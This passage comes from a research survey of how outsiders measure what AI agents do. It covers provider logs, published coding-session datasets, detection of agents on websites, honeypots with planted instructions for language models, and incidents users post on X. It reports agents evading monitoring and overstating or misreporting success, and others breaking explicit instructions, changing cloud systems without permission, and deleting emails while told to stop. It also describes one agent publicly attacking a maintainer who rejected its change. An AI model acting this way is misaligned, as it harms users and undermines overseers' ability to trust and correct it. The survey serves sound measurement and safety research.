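Findings about tracker settings probably go out of date fastest, because a company can remove a tracker without changing the model. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that collected conversation data before Bekos and colleagues ran their sessions with VisibleV8. After the researchers reported their findings, TheLawGPT corrected its tracker's configuration. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the report to the relevant teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged it. So at least three of the 21 cases had changed before the paper appeared, though any platform could since have added trackers. Oliveira and colleagues notified the providers and data protection authorities, and Rijo reports that Spain's authority has asked for a European-level review.

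The makers of browser agents responded in more varied ways to the 13 reports from Ukani and colleagues. Perplexity had added the missing phishing warnings to Comet by early December 2025. Amazon paid a reward for a report of the same problem in its Nova Act agent, and Google gave the report about Project Mariner its second-highest priority, but both companies were still investigating. OpenAI dismissed its report of the problem. Browserbase, the maker of Director, dismissed all four reports it received, including one about its outdated browser, but updated the browser within weeks. Anthropic asked for more information about three reports, and Browser Use didn't reply to two.

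The findings about models' choices also need new tests. Ukani and colleagues used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer model might handle a request for a password or a cookie banner differently. The browser assistants are older still, and their most common default model was GPT-4o mini. The researchers found that Merlin collected form entries in the version they installed (7.3.2 in the draft), but later updates may have changed that.

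Seven browser agents relied on remote models, and this is less likely to have changed because moving the model onto the user's computer would mean redesigning the product.

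## What do records of real users' sessions show agents doing?

The tests of browser agents used an invented shopper with an invented password, whereas records of real sessions cover users' own tasks. The companies that run the agents hold the largest sets of these records, and developers and researchers have also published smaller sets of complete sessions. The records show that agents mostly work in short bursts and that users often correct them. They include few known cases of lasting damage. They provide little evidence about leaks because none of the main studies counted leaks.

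### Providers' logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions and on tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can follow a session there from start to finish. The API carries a wider range of agents, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed each tool call separately.

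Claude, rather than Anthropic's staff, read the sessions and answered set questions about them, such as how risky an action was on a scale from 1 to 10 or why a user had interrupted. The system then grouped similar actions under short descriptions and dropped any group with too few tool calls or too few customers. Staff saw the descriptions and the average scores. Dropping small groups makes the descriptions unlikely to identify a customer, but it also hides actions that only a few customers' agents take, which could include a rare kind of leak. Staff couldn't check Claude's labels against customers' data, so they tested the labels on internal data where they could.

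In Claude Code, the median turn, which runs from a user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though this figure later fell somewhat. Turn length is a rough measure of how independently an agent works, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

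Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

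Anthropic had Claude assess the risk of 998,481 tool calls from its API, and most scored low. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The riskiest groups of calls included code for stealing access keys, with an average risk score of 6.0, and retrieval of patients' medical records, with 4.4. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent thefts were security tests. It also can't tell whether an agent that ordered a financial trade was using real money.

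The API figures describe individual calls and are hard to convert into figures about sessions. If every session had 40 tool calls and the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible occurred at random, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one. If instead a few agents that send email all day made most of the irreversible calls, the share of sessions would be far lower. Claude saw the conversation that led up to each call, but Anthropic couldn't follow what happened afterwards, such as whether the agent corrected a mistake or a person reviewed the result in the customer's own software.

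Three later provider studies cover more sessions or different questions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, close to Anthropic's figure, but a few very long turns raised the average to more than six minutes. Users directly triggered only 13% of the calls to the model, and the agent's own loop triggered the rest. At least one tool failed in 9% of turns. The researchers collected no prompts, file contents or tool arguments, so they couldn't distinguish a mistyped file name from a blocked attempt to read a password file.

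Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which command to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. So if an agent contacts an unexpected server, the user probably didn't choose that step. A model labeled who made the decisions. Anthropic could check some of the model's other labels against automatic measurements, and more than 90% of the sessions it classed as writing or changing code did show changed lines.

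OpenAI's researchers also used automated classifiers instead of reading messages. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long the tasks people gave to Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who had set at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% about five months later. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week, which makes it harder to watch any one of them. The classifier sorted tasks by the outcome the user requested, so the results show what people delegated but not what the agents did to achieve it.

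### Sessions that developers chose to publish

Outsiders can examine an agent's individual actions only if someone publishes the sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, or project folders, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers joined by installing Entire.io, a logging tool that saves a transcript of each session in the repository. Each record contains the user's prompts, the agent's replies, and its tool calls with their results. It also links the session to a commit, a saved set of changes, and marks whether the agent or the developer wrote each line.

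Before releasing the data, the researchers removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials. This protects the developers and anyone they mentioned, but it also removes the values a researcher would search for to find a leak.

In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. In another 25%, it wrote none of it but helped in other ways, such as explaining existing code. Shell commands made up more than 45% of tool calls, so a study that looked only at edited files would miss much of what agents do. Developers kept 59.4% of the agents' code, compared with 44% in an earlier release of about 6,000 sessions, so anyone who quotes a SWE-chat figure needs to say which release it comes from.

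Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. More serious behaviour was rarer. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat by Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%.

SWE-chat offers a partial check on Anthropic's figures. Its Claude Code turns had a median length of about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes, so both sources show mostly short turns and a few very long ones. However, Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while in SWE-chat Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The developers who publish their sessions may work differently from most customers,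 and the two studies may also have defined clarification requests differently.

SWE-chat probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because its records depend on developers saving their work. A model rated each session's success out of 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without being recorded, and each would have scored zero, the true average would be 65.9.

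### Logs from a public platform

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) also includes failed sessions, because the researchers didn't need developers to install or save anything. GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers, and anyone can open the agents' logs for public repositories on its website. The researchers searched nearly 1.9 million public repositories with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) and found 635,886 sessions in 40,565 of them, from May 2025 to September 2026. Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result.

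The dataset includes sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose pull request (a proposal to add the agent's changes to the project) was never accepted. Researchers can therefore compare what agents do when they succeed or fail, and look for unwanted actions in work that developers discarded. The first analysis of the data counts triggers, tools and models but does not give a failure rate.

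The two datasets define a session differently. AgentLogs counts each run of the agent, so a developer who makes a request and then asks for two corrections creates three sessions. SWE-chat would count the same exchange as one session with three prompts. By session count, AgentLogs appears to be about 35 times as large as SWE-chat, but it contains about 20 times as many conversations and 2.8 times as many requests.

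A rejected pull request is also an imperfect sign of failure. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 pull requests by Copilot, including 20 that the researchers examined closely. Developers often had the agent attempt the same problem several times, opening a new pull request each time, to explore solutions, so some rejected pull requests may be drafts that had served their purpose.

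AgentLogs covers a narrow range of conditions. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs for which the researchers could identify the agent. Each run takes place in a fresh, isolated environment, whereas an agent on a developer's laptop may have access to personal files, saved passwords and email. The logs are therefore better evidence about how agents handle code than about how they handle their users' private data.

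### What is lost when researchers remove the text

Deleting the text of a session makes it safer to publish. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. They replaced identities with pseudonyms and deleted the text of user messages, tool inputs and tool outputs, but kept the length of each text, the timings and the amount of model use.

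This is enough to measure workload. A request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but half led to two or fewer. Tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of the time tools spent running.

A record of a command's type, duration and output length isn't enough to identify a leak or an unwanted act. Running a project's tests and uploading the user's private keys can each appear as one shell command that took three seconds and returned a few hundred characters. Without the prompt, a researcher also can't tell whether the user asked for the command. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this limitation, which also applies to Microsoft's 13.5 million Copilot sessions.

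### Conflicts between developers and agents

With complete transcripts, researchers can look for moments when a user objected. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They took 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat and the rest from public files exported by SpecStory, another logging tool. They counted a conflict only if the developer corrected the agent or complained.

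A language model read each session, described every conflict it found and quoted the evidence. It often reported a conflict where the developer hadn't objected, or blamed the agent for something that couldn't be determined from the log. A second pass therefore checked each claim against its quotations and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 claims. The model then sorted these into categories. An episode can belong to more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

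| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
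| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Agents broke instructions in ways ranging from asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to, to changing cloud systems without permission and putting users' data at risk. Misreporting usually meant the agent declared a task finished when it wasn't. Conflicts per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of them.

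Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also labelled 100 episodes themselves to test the model's categories. The model matched their agreed labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for the severity of damage. The experts had initially agreed with each other on severity in 71% of cases.

That weakness matters for the most reassuring result, that few episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. According to the model's labels, 90.5% of the episodes cost the developer only effort or trust, 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved. If just 1% of the 1,361 cases labelled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the 11 would become about 25. The evidence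 supports the conclusion that such damage was rare among the conflicts developers complained about, but it doesn't establish a precise rate.

This figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls seemed irreversible. Anthropic counted every such call, including emails that the user wanted to send, while Tang and colleagues counted only harm within conflicts.

Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, so the logs don't show how often anyone undid the harm. In 91.5% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3.0%. The other episodes may have ended well too, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a repair worked.

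The rate of conflict depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues counted only well-documented breakdowns and found about five per 100 turns in command-line sessions, more than two-thirds of which came from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues included every correction and found that users objected in about 46 of every 100 turns.

Neither method finds problems that the developer missed or fixed without comment. This is especially serious for leaks. Developers can see that a button doesn't work, but they have no reason to complain about a file if they don't know the agent sent it to an outside server. None of the seven categories covers data disclosure, but that isn't evidence that agents kept developers' data private.

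### What the builders of agents report

Surveys can cover systems whose logs companies won't release. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. They based their main results on the 86 surveyed systems in regular or pilot use. The results rely on builders' descriptions of their own systems. Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, and people with successful systems may have been more willing to take part.

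Both the survey and the logs show that agents usually do a limited amount of work before a person steps in. Practitioners said that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In Microsoft's records, three-quarters of turns had about eight tool calls or fewer. The comparison is loose because practitioners described the usual behaviour of a whole system rather than individual turns, and a "step" may include more than a tool call.

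Two other figures are close but measure different things. In the survey, 74% of systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and Anthropic estimated that 73% of API tool calls had some human involvement. A company can have staff grade an agent's answers every month without anyone supervising the agent as it acts.

The survey and the logs differ most on which fields agents serve. Of the 69 deployed systems in the survey, 48% served technology and 44% served finance and banking, with some counted in both. In Anthropic's API data, software engineering accounted for nearly half of tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Both can be true because the survey counts each system once, however little it runs, while the logs count every tool call, and a coding agent may make dozens of calls for a single request.

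### Why the records are mostly about coding

All the open collections described here come from software development. Programmers adopted agents early, and many already publish their work on GitHub, where a logging tool can store a transcript beside the code. Patients and bank customers don't usually publish what they do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that there is little evidence about which environments agents can reach.

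The low rate of lasting damage in these coding sessions can't be applied to agents that handle medical records, payments or private letters. Mistakes in coding are unusually easy to find and undo, because developers can run tests to check an agent's work and can often use Git to restore a file it damaged. If an agent sends a patient's diagnosis to a company, nobody can take it back, and the patient may never learn that it was sent. Developers who publish their sessions have also chosen projects that they are willing to show to strangers.

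Providers have records of such work, but outsiders can't inspect them. The main exception to the focus on coding is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), in which researchers at Harvard and Perplexity classified requests that 100,000 users made to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, between July and October 2025. Productivity, which includes managing email, documents and online accounts, was the largest category, with 36% of requests. Learning made up 21% and shopping 10%. Across all categories, 55% of requests were for personal purposes.

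The study shows that people do give agents access to correspondence and money. Its categories include sending emails, making purchases, and buying and selling shares. It has no health category, so the clinic booking would have to go under something like calendars or services. The study left out business customers, private browsing and people who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training, so it may have missed many of the most sensitive tasks. The researchers classified what users asked for, so an email request would be counted the same way even if the agent attached the wrong person's medical report.

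## What can websites, decoy servers and public reports reveal about agents?

Providers keep most session records to themselves, but agents also leave evidence with people who can't see those records. A clinic's website receives whatever an agent types into its form. A server under attack can log the attacker's commands, and some users post screenshots when an agent misbehaves. Researchers can collect this evidence without a provider's help, but they have to work out whether an agent was responsible, and they seldom know how many other sessions passed without incident.

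### Recognising an agent on a website

A request to a website normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program sending it. Many browser agents run in a version of Chrome and send much the same string as a person's browser. If the agent runs on the user's laptop, its requests also come from the user's internet connection. Some companies add a cryptographic signature to their agents' requests, but signing is voluntary.

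Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (*FP-Agent*, 2026) tested whether a website could recognise agents without such help. They built a site where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum, and gave each visitor a separate address to identify who produced each record. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Comet, made 1,000 visits each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. A script on the pages recorded properties of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

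The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the rest. The classifier that used only browser properties had an F1 score of 0.82, partly because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. With behaviour alone the score was above 0.999, and with both it was 1. The agents were easy to tell from people because their pointers jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the page. Some pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed were much faster and more regular than the students.

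Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also recorded how each visitor's software set up its connection and arranged its requests. They ran six agents 30 times each on seven test pages, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages). Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical connection settings, and a classifier that used only those settings never identified Gemini correctly. A classifier that used behaviour distinguished all six agents and the people without error.

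Two features of the experiment may have made this easier. All the participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which protected their privacy but meant that a classifier could learn to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the measurements most likely to reveal the machine, the F1 score for recognising people by their connections fell from 0.966 to 0.836, while the score for recognising them by their behaviour stayed perfect. But that perfect score may partly come from a quirk of this set of test pages, because four of the agents skipped the last page in every run and the behavioural measurements included which pages a visitor had opened.

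### Why a perfect test score doesn't apply to open traffic

A classifier trained on seven agents and a group of students can assign only those eight labels, so it will mislabel an eighth agent as a person or as one of the seven. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that one detector with only "human" and "bot" labels classified 39.1% of real agents as human. Adding a label for agents and training on examples of them eliminated these errors. The signal that distinguished the agents came from the software operating the browser, not from the model's reasoning, so an update to that software could remove it.

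Classifiers also make errors on new tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained theirs on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 with browser properties included. Neither study tested its classifier on later versions of the agents.

Even for known agents doing familiar tasks, the tests included too few visits by people to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. The *FP-Agent* test set had about 109 such visits. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2.7% of visits by people would still get all 109 right about one time in 20, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, on a website where one visit in 100 is by an agent, most of the flagged visits would be by people, even if the classifier caught every agent.

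Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Of the seven agents tested, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favours *FP-Agent*, which had been trained on visits by the same agents. But it shows that a website can't count agents by counting the visitors its bot protection blocks.

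### Coding agents that fetch pages directly

Coding agents often download a page without opening it in a browser. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, set up a documentation site and gave nine coding agents and six AI assistants the same prompt, which asked for the documentation at the site's address. He tested each product three times and recorded every request to the server. Nine of the 15 products made one request per prompt, four made two, and the coding agents Junie and Cline made three and four respectively. The pattern was the same in all three trials.

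Aider was the only coding agent whose user-agent string contained its own name. Claude Code appeared as Axios, a software library many other programs use, and Cline and Junie appeared as curl, a common download tool. The assistants were easier to recognise because their strings contained names such as "ChatGPT-User" and "Claude-User".

Most of the coding agents also didn't run the scripts on the page. Website analytics usually depend on such scripts to record clicks, scrolling and time spent reading, so a developer whose agent reads the documentation doesn't appear in those figures. The behavioural detectors have the same weakness. *FP-Agent* needs its own script to run in the visitor's browser, so it can't measure an agent that only downloads the page. A server log still contains the request, but often can't show whether an agent or an ordinary program made it.

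### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that researchers set up to attract attackers. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, almost all its traffic is suspicious. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe an early attempt, begun in 2024, to find AI agents among the attackers. They made the decoys look easy to break into and placed instructions for a language model in the text that attackers would see. An ordinary attack program would ignore the instructions. A person could follow them but would usually take longer than a model, so the researchers also measured response times.

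In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, and the researchers identified eight possible agents. In at least one of these cases, long pauses between commands suggested that the attacker was human. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed a total of 16,629,593 interactions.

A single ordinary program can make thousands of attempts, so eight in about eight million, or one in a million, isn't the share of attackers who used agents. Eight is also an unreliable count of the agents that attacked the decoys, because an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like any other program. The decoys covered only one type of remote login service, at ten internet addresses.

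Such decoys probably now miss a larger share of agents. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Some agents can also recognise decoys and avoid them. Detections could therefore fall because models have improved, even if attacks are no rarer.

Pasquini and colleagues instead built decoys that ask for written information as a normal step towards something the attacker wants, and identified the model from how it wrote. In tests with 15 models, they named the right one at least 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. In a separate test, they correctly identified in 92% of runs which of four harnesses an agent was using. The researchers ran these attacks themselves, so the results don't show how many real attackers use agents. Honeypots of any kind also provide little evidence about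 leaks in ordinary use, because an agent booking an appointment has no reason to visit one.

### Marks in public code

Coding agents leave marks in the projects they work on. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these marks on GitHub. They include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, lines that credit the agent as a commit's co-author, and the names agents give to branches (separate lines of work within a project). In October 2025, a simple search found about 2.7 million matches for Claude Code's co-author address. The researchers estimated that between 15% and 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of a coding agent at that time, and that adoption was growing steeply.

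Both the presence and the absence of a mark can mislead. Developers can turn off the co-author line, and some tell their agent never to sign its work. More than 40% of the projects with signs of an agent had none in their commits. The agent may have written code there without signing it, or somebody may have added an instruction file and never used the agent. About 20% of the projects with instruction or settings files for an agent kept all of those files out of the public copy.

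Comparisons between agents are also risky because developers work with them differently. By October 2025, developers had accepted 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's. Codex users tend to revise the work privately before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. The site that published these figures had none for Claude Code because that agent didn't normally use pull requests until late September 2025. Claude Code was the most widely adopted agent in the researchers' own study.

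These marks usually show only the finished work, not the prompt or the commands the agent ran, both of which *AgentLogs* records. Researchers can use them to estimate how far agents have spread in public software projects, but not to tell whether an agent read a private file while working.

### Tools on offer

The tools that developers publish for agents are another public source. In *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, which give agents access to outside services. The count covers November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it, or change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money.

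Tools that change things made up 36% of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% at the start to 65% in the latest month. This is good evidence that developers' interest shifted towards agents that act, but weaker evidence about what agents did. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download records an installation, not a tool call. A company that installs a payment tool on 500 temporary machines and never uses it adds 500 times as many downloads as a shop that installs it once and has its agent make 10,000 payments. The figures also leave out many connectors built into products such as Claude, and servers that agents use over the internet without installing anything.

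Stein compared downloads with usage counts from one registry, Smithery. Tools for computing work made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, so downloads seem to overstate programming's share of use. Researchers can still use the supply of tools to spot new risks. The institute's summary of *How are AI agents used?* reports that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, though payments themselves may not have grown at the same rate.

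### Incidents that users post

Users sometimes post evidence of unwanted acts by agents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such posts. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so most of their cases need not involve a hidden plan.

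The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in the remaining posts from 0 to 9. They kept posts that scored at least 5, then merged posts about the same event.

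| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In the one incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In other cases, an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and an agent that had lost access to a chat service kept posting from another agent's account. If such a case is authentic, the behaviour happens outside the laboratory, however rarely.

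The total of 698 is less certain. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the model on 52 posts, and its scores agreed with two experts' scores slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But they chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, and 52 is too few to measure a low error rate. If the model wrongly accepted 0.2% of the irrelevant posts among the 183,420, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes.

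### Did unwanted acts become more common?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown in line with the screened posts, the last month would have had about 112, so a general rise in complaints can't explain the whole increase. But as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge, people may have begun paying more attention to well-documented cases and reporting more of them. Users may also have learned to attach a full transcript where they had previously posted only a complaint, and a post with a transcript scores higher even if the agent's behaviour is the same.

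Growth in use is harder to rule out, since neither comparison measures it. Several popular agents came out during the five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email. In the UK institute's figures, downloads of agent tools rose from about 80,000 a month to 14 million in little more than a year. At a steady pace, that is a four- to sixfold increase every four months, about the time between the first and last months of the X data. Downloads are a rough guide to use, and the growth may not have been steady, but more use could plausibly account for the whole trend.

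Fabricated posts could inflate the total without affecting the trend. If one post in five was fake in both months, removing the fakes would reduce both counts by the same proportion and leave the increase at 4.9-fold. Fabrication explains the trend only if fakes became a larger share of posts, which is possible if dramatic stories about agents attracted more readers. The scoring model checked for signs of jokes and promotion, but it couldn't authenticate screenshots. Links to chats on a provider's website are much harder to fake than screenshots, so researchers could test this explanation by checking whether incidents with such links increased as fast as the rest.

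The data therefore support a rise in well-documented public reports, but they don't show that agents became more likely to misbehave in a given session. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the same distinction.

### The unknown denominator

A rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened. The number of public reports depends on three things:

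reports = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that users post

Researchers observe only the left-hand side. The invented figures below show how reports can double while agents become safer.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that users post | 5% | 5% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

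The incident rate per session has halved, but use has quadrupled, so incidents and reports have both doubled. The number of people harmed may also have doubled, which matters to a regulator even if each session is safer. If users had also become twice as likely to post about an incident, there would be 200 reports in June.

The share of incidents that users post about also depends on the kind of incident. Users seldom notice leaks, so a lack of reports about them would not show that leaks are rarer than file deletions.

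Websites can partly avoid the problem, because they record uneventful visits too. If a clinic recognises 200 visits by agents and 30 volunteer a diagnosis the clinic didn't need, it can report a rate of 15%. The rate applies only to the clinic's own form and to agents its detector recognises. The clinic also doesn't know how many of the 200 agents had a diagnosis to reveal, or whether patients had told their agents to mention it.

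## What can outsiders learn about data once it reaches a provider's servers?

A clinic can count what agents type into its form, and a proxy on the patient's laptop can record what her browser sends. Neither can show what the company running the agent does with her diagnosis afterwards. The phone studies had the same limitation. Once an app had sent a location to its developer, the developer could pass it to an advertiser from its own servers, and no log on the phone would record the transfer.

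The gap is wider for agents than for phone apps because the provider's machines do more of the work. Many apps sent data to advertising companies directly from the phone, where researchers could observe the transfer. With a cloud agent, even the first transfer to another company starts on the provider's servers. An agent on the user's laptop also leaves some steps to the provider, such as when Claude Code has the provider run a web search.

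Outsiders cannot directly observe what happens to data on a provider's servers, so they have looked for the effects of its use, read the interfaces that companies publish, worked inside the companies and used the law.

### Inferring data use from advertising

Smart speakers posed this problem before agents did. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) studied Amazon's Echo, which carries out spoken requests and which other companies extend with app-like "skills". The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers' router could record only which servers the speaker contacted. Of 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon, 31 contacted third parties and two contacted their own developers. Amazon interprets each request before passing it to the skill, so for most skills the researchers could not see where data went after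 it reached Amazon.

The researchers therefore looked at what advertisers would pay to reach the speaker's owner. They invented nine users, each with one interest, such as fashion or travel, and gave each a separate Amazon account, speaker and internet address. They installed the 50 most reviewed skills for each interest and had a computer voice speak the sample commands. A tenth user, the control, had an account and a speaker but no skills.

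On many websites, advertisers bid for each ad space in an auction that runs partly in the visitor's browser, where a researcher can read the bids. The researchers visited 200 such sites in browsers logged in to the ten Amazon accounts. Because bids vary with the day, the website and the position on the page, all ten browsers visited the same sites at the same time from the same place. The researchers compared only ad spaces that loaded for every user. They also discarded any changes the websites made to the browsers' stored data, so that the visits would not create new interests.

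The bids showed no clear difference in six rounds of visits before anyone spoke to the speakers. The table shows the results of 25 rounds afterwards.

| User's interest | Median bid, as a multiple of the control's | Significantly higher than the control? |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 5.2 | Yes |
| Religion | 4.0 | Yes |
| Connected cars | 3.3 | Yes |
| Dating | 3.3 | Yes |
| Travel and navigation | 3.3 | Yes |
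| Fashion | 3.0 | Yes |
| Smart home | 2.4 | No |
| Wine and other drinks | 2.2 | No |
| Health and fitness | 1.9 | No |

The study's six significant results are better evidence than its best-known finding, bids up to 30 times higher. For the users in those six results, a randomly chosen bid would beat a randomly chosen control bid between 66% and 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The 30-times figure compares the highest bids for the health user with the average bid for the control, and a highest bid will exceed an average even if advertisers treat the two users alike. The health user's bids as a whole were not significantly higher than the control's.

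The control rules out explanations that would affect every user, such as a holiday that raises all bids. The rounds before anyone spoke help rule out differences between the accounts, though six rounds could miss a small difference. But the researchers had only one account for each interest and compared all nine with the same control. If something unrelated had lowered the control's bids in the later rounds, all nine accounts would have appeared more valuable. The researchers could have tested for this by using several control accounts.

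The traffic helps identify who passed on the data, which bids alone can't do. The travel user's speaker contacted only Amazon, so Amazon was probably the source of whatever raised that user's bids. Iqbal and colleagues also looked at 41 advertising companies that match their cookies with Amazon's, which helps them recognise the same visitor. These companies bid more than others for most of the users. However, they also bid about three times as much as others, on average, for the control, which had no interests to share. Their higher bids are therefore weak evidence that Amazon gave them data. Bids also don't show what form any shared data took, since a label such as "traveller" could raise them without a recording or transcript leaving Amazon.

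Researchers could test agents in the same way by giving invented patients different diagnoses and recording which advertisements they receive. Attributing the advertisements to the provider would be harder than it was with the Echo, whose users revealed their interests only through the speaker. A booking agent also gives the diagnosis to the clinic's website, and a tracker there could lead to the same advertisements. The researchers would need to run the bookings on their own websites, without trackers.

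Like the profiling tests of browser assistants, the method would miss a diagnosis that a provider only stored, showed to staff or used to train a model.

### What third parties ask for

OpenAI lets people build custom GPTs and connect them to outside services through "Actions". When ChatGPT uses an Action, OpenAI's servers send the data, so the transfer doesn't appear in the user's network traffic. But each Action needs a written specification of what information the service accepts. The model uses this specification, and outsiders can download it.

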